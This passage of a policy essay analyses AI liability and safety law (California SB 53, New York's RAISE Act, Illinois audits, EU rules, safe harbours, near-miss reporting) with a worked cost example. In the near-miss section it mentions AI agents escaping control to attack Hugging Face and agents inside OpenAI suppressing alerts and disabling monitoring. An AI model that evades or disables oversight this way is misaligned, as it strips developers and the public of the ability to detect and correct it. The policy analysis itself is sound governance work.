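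*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the California law, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, so the threshold is well within the range of compensable harm. The definition also requires that the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control, so a developer can't satisfy the law by improving its self-harm filter.

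SB 53 doesn't require any particular precaution against these dangers. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including security against theft and the risk that a model used inside the company evades supervision. A developer that promises to isolate every cyber test must do so, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" requires almost nothing, so the law may encourage developers to promise less.

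The penalties are also small. If the developer in the example promised containment and didn't provide it, California would have to prove 40 violations, and New York 14, before the maximum penalties matched what the developer saved in one year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

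California and New York had both considered stricter rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's governor vetoed a tougher predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, the kind of precaution against catastrophe that a judgment-proof company has no reason to pay for. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the ban with duties like California's, but it also creates an office, funded by developers, that can make further rules.

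These laws do cover experimental models that have almost no users who could sue. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York has a similar rule. A developer that had never considered how its test agents might escape would at least have to describe how it manages that danger.

Illinois also requires an auditor to check the developer's account every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the law's most significant difference from the other two. An earlier version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out. Illinois developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days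 of receiving it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The auditor could discover, for example, that tests the developer described as isolated had an internet connection. But the audit covers compliance, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

The EU comes closest to requiring measures against catastrophe, because its AI Act makes developers reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. A voluntary code of practice names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers still propose their own precautions, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model if it finds these inadequate. A company with $20 billion of yearly revenue could also be fined 3% of it, or $600 million, which is 15 times the yearly cost of containment in the example.

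The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Reporting near misses

A duty to report near misses could still provide warnings after a developer has prevented the injuries that would have led to lawsuits, but only if it covers events in which nobody gets hurt.

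California's and New York's laws mostly fail this test. Under both, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that later suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI fit that description better. If an agent escaped through a gap in security without deceiving the developer or injuring anyone, the state might never have a record of it.

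California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident, and OpenAI didn't notice one until Hugging Face told it. The reports are also confidential. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but they won't name companies or describe individual cases. Other developers may therefore not learn enough to avoid the same mistake.

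A better rule would also make developers record what their safeguards block. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped 90% of near misses raised the chance that a hidden fault would eventually cause a catastrophe from 1 in 61 to 1 in 7. If the developer investigated the blocked attempts and found the fault in half of them, the chance would fall to 1 in 34. The filter would still protect users, and the developer would no longer lose most of the warnings.

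Developers will be reluctant to write reports that plaintiffs can use against them. Aviation offers a partial solution. US pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's report out of court while letting victims prove the underlying facts with other evidence.

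Schwarcz and Wolff favor California's emphasis on reporting over stricter liability, partly because insurers spent two decades without good data on cyberattacks. They accept that regulators, like insurers, don't yet know which AI safeguards work. Reports from every developer could help show which ones do. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator has information about the risk that companies lack, and can use it to correct companies that underestimate the danger.

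Schwarcz and Wolff also write that SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. That cap applies only to penalties for breaking SB 53. The law expressly preserves other remedies, so victims could still sue for their losses.

### Making ordinary claims easier

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes almost the opposite approach. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the directive as part of a response to the disadvantages people face in proving claims against AI companies. The EU never adopted a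 companion AI Liability Directive.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. Chatbot developers therefore have more reason to adopt self-harm filters and age checks. Disclaimers may be less useful to them, because the preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

This could help with larger risks if it raises damages above $120 million a year, the point in the example at which the developer uses alignment training as well as its filter. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

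### When following a standard limits liability

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets a set standard. It can give a developer a financial reason to take precautions that the threat of damages alone would never justify, but only if the standard includes them.

Suppose a safe harbour removed all the damages that the developer in the example would owe. Without it, the developer buys the filter and pays $55 million a year, including damages.

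| Standard | Yearly cost of meeting it | Developer's choice | Uninsurable harm left | Harm that victims bear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $5m | Meet the standard | $990m | $50m |
| Filter and containment | $45m | Meet the standard | $693m | $49m |
| Filter, training and containment | $75m | Buy only the filter and pay damages | $990m | None |

The second standard makes containment worth buying, because $45 million is less than $55 million, but it leaves ordinary victims with nothing. A safe harbour that removed only half the damages would be fairer to them, but meeting the second standard would then cost $69.5 million, so the developer would refuse to meet it. The first standard is the worst, because it takes away the victims' compensation without reducing uninsurable harm.

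Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that shielding developers from lawsuits in return for light measures, such as transparency and outside checks, would greatly weaken their incentive to do anything those measures don't require. Compulsory insurance would not restore that incentive, because premiums would stop reflecting risks for which nobody could sue.

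The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a 2026 bill separate from SB 315, is an example of a badly designed safe harbour. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that an AI system commits autonomously. A developer would be protected only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed its own safety protocol, and had published a report on the model.

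The protocol need only include a high-level summary of the developer's tests, thresholds and precautions, and the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety and security requirements, which are stricter, or by giving a federal agency access to its models. A developer that wanted to save money would choose the easiest of these routes.

The shield would remove liability where damages could still deter carelessness. At $10 million a life, 100 deaths would cost $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. A careless developer could owe $990 million if its system killed 99 people, but nothing if it killed 100. If better containment would reduce the deaths in an accident from 150 to 90, the developer would pay for the containment and then face $900 million of claims. The shield would not affect ordinary claims, so the developer would still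 buy the self-harm filter.

California's SB 813 started with a more promising design. Early versions in 2025 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against injury and property damage claims. Legislators later amended the bill. Outside certification is stricter than letting developers write their own standard, but organisations competing for developers' business might ask for less to attract it. The state would have to check that certification required measures such as containment, and update the requirements as models changed.

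### Liability or regulation first

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want tort law to supplement regulation, mostly by filling gaps until governments regulate properly. As Weil summarises their view, tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms, may develop too slowly, and may not stop some developers from acting carelessly. They suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes US nuclear operators buy insurance but limits their liability.

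Weil wants liability to be the main policy tool. He argues that developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause will probably follow any safety practice that is clearly worth its cost, even if no rule requires it. In the example, the developer would adopt containment only if it also had to pay for uninsurable harm. His argument therefore depends on punitive damages for near misses. Without them, the case for a rule requiring containment is much stronger.

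Weil's argument about unknown precautions is more persuasive. A regulator can make companies adopt an established practice, but it can't easily make them look for a better one. For this reason, Weil considers Price-Anderson a poor model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, he argues, but no rule short of a ban on more capable models could guarantee that AI is safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

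The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate the release of open models, set security rules, and help developers resist hackers working for foreign states. These measures concern catastrophic risk much more than ordinary injuries.

Dean Ball fears that lawsuits will hold back software. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he also argues that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to disregard such enormous costs. If he is right, raising the damages for a remote disaster won't help much, even if the company could pay them, but a rule that managers have to follow this year might help.

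Ball would let AI companies and their business customers divide responsibility for most ordinary harms by contract, in exchange for protection from tort claims. He suggests that technical standards limited to catastrophic risk could accompany this system. The standards would then cover the harms that damages deter least, but third parties injured in smaller accidents would depend on contracts they had no part in writing.

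### Paying for safety research

Neither liability nor regulation gives a developer enough reason to pay for research that also helps its competitors. In *The limits of liability*, Weil calls this a separate market failure. He suggests prizes and public subsidies, with private philanthropy continuing to help.

Research can change which measure is cheapest. With the filter running, containment saves the developer in the example only $1 million a year. If publicly funded engineers brought its annual cost below that, the developer would buy it just to avoid lawsuits. A cheaper precaution would also be easier for a regulator to require or for a safe harbour to include.

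Public researchers can also check results that developers have little reason to question. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's work on reward hacking, it found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in its own models. That finding would matter to a regulator that had already required the technique.

The money has to go to the right research. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, but only if the legislature provides the funds, and the law doesn't reserve the cluster for work on catastrophic risk. Prizes for high scores on safety tests could also reward the wrong work, since Ren and colleagues found that about half of such tests mostly measured general capability. A prize for containing an agent that is trying to escape would be harder to win just by building a more capable model.
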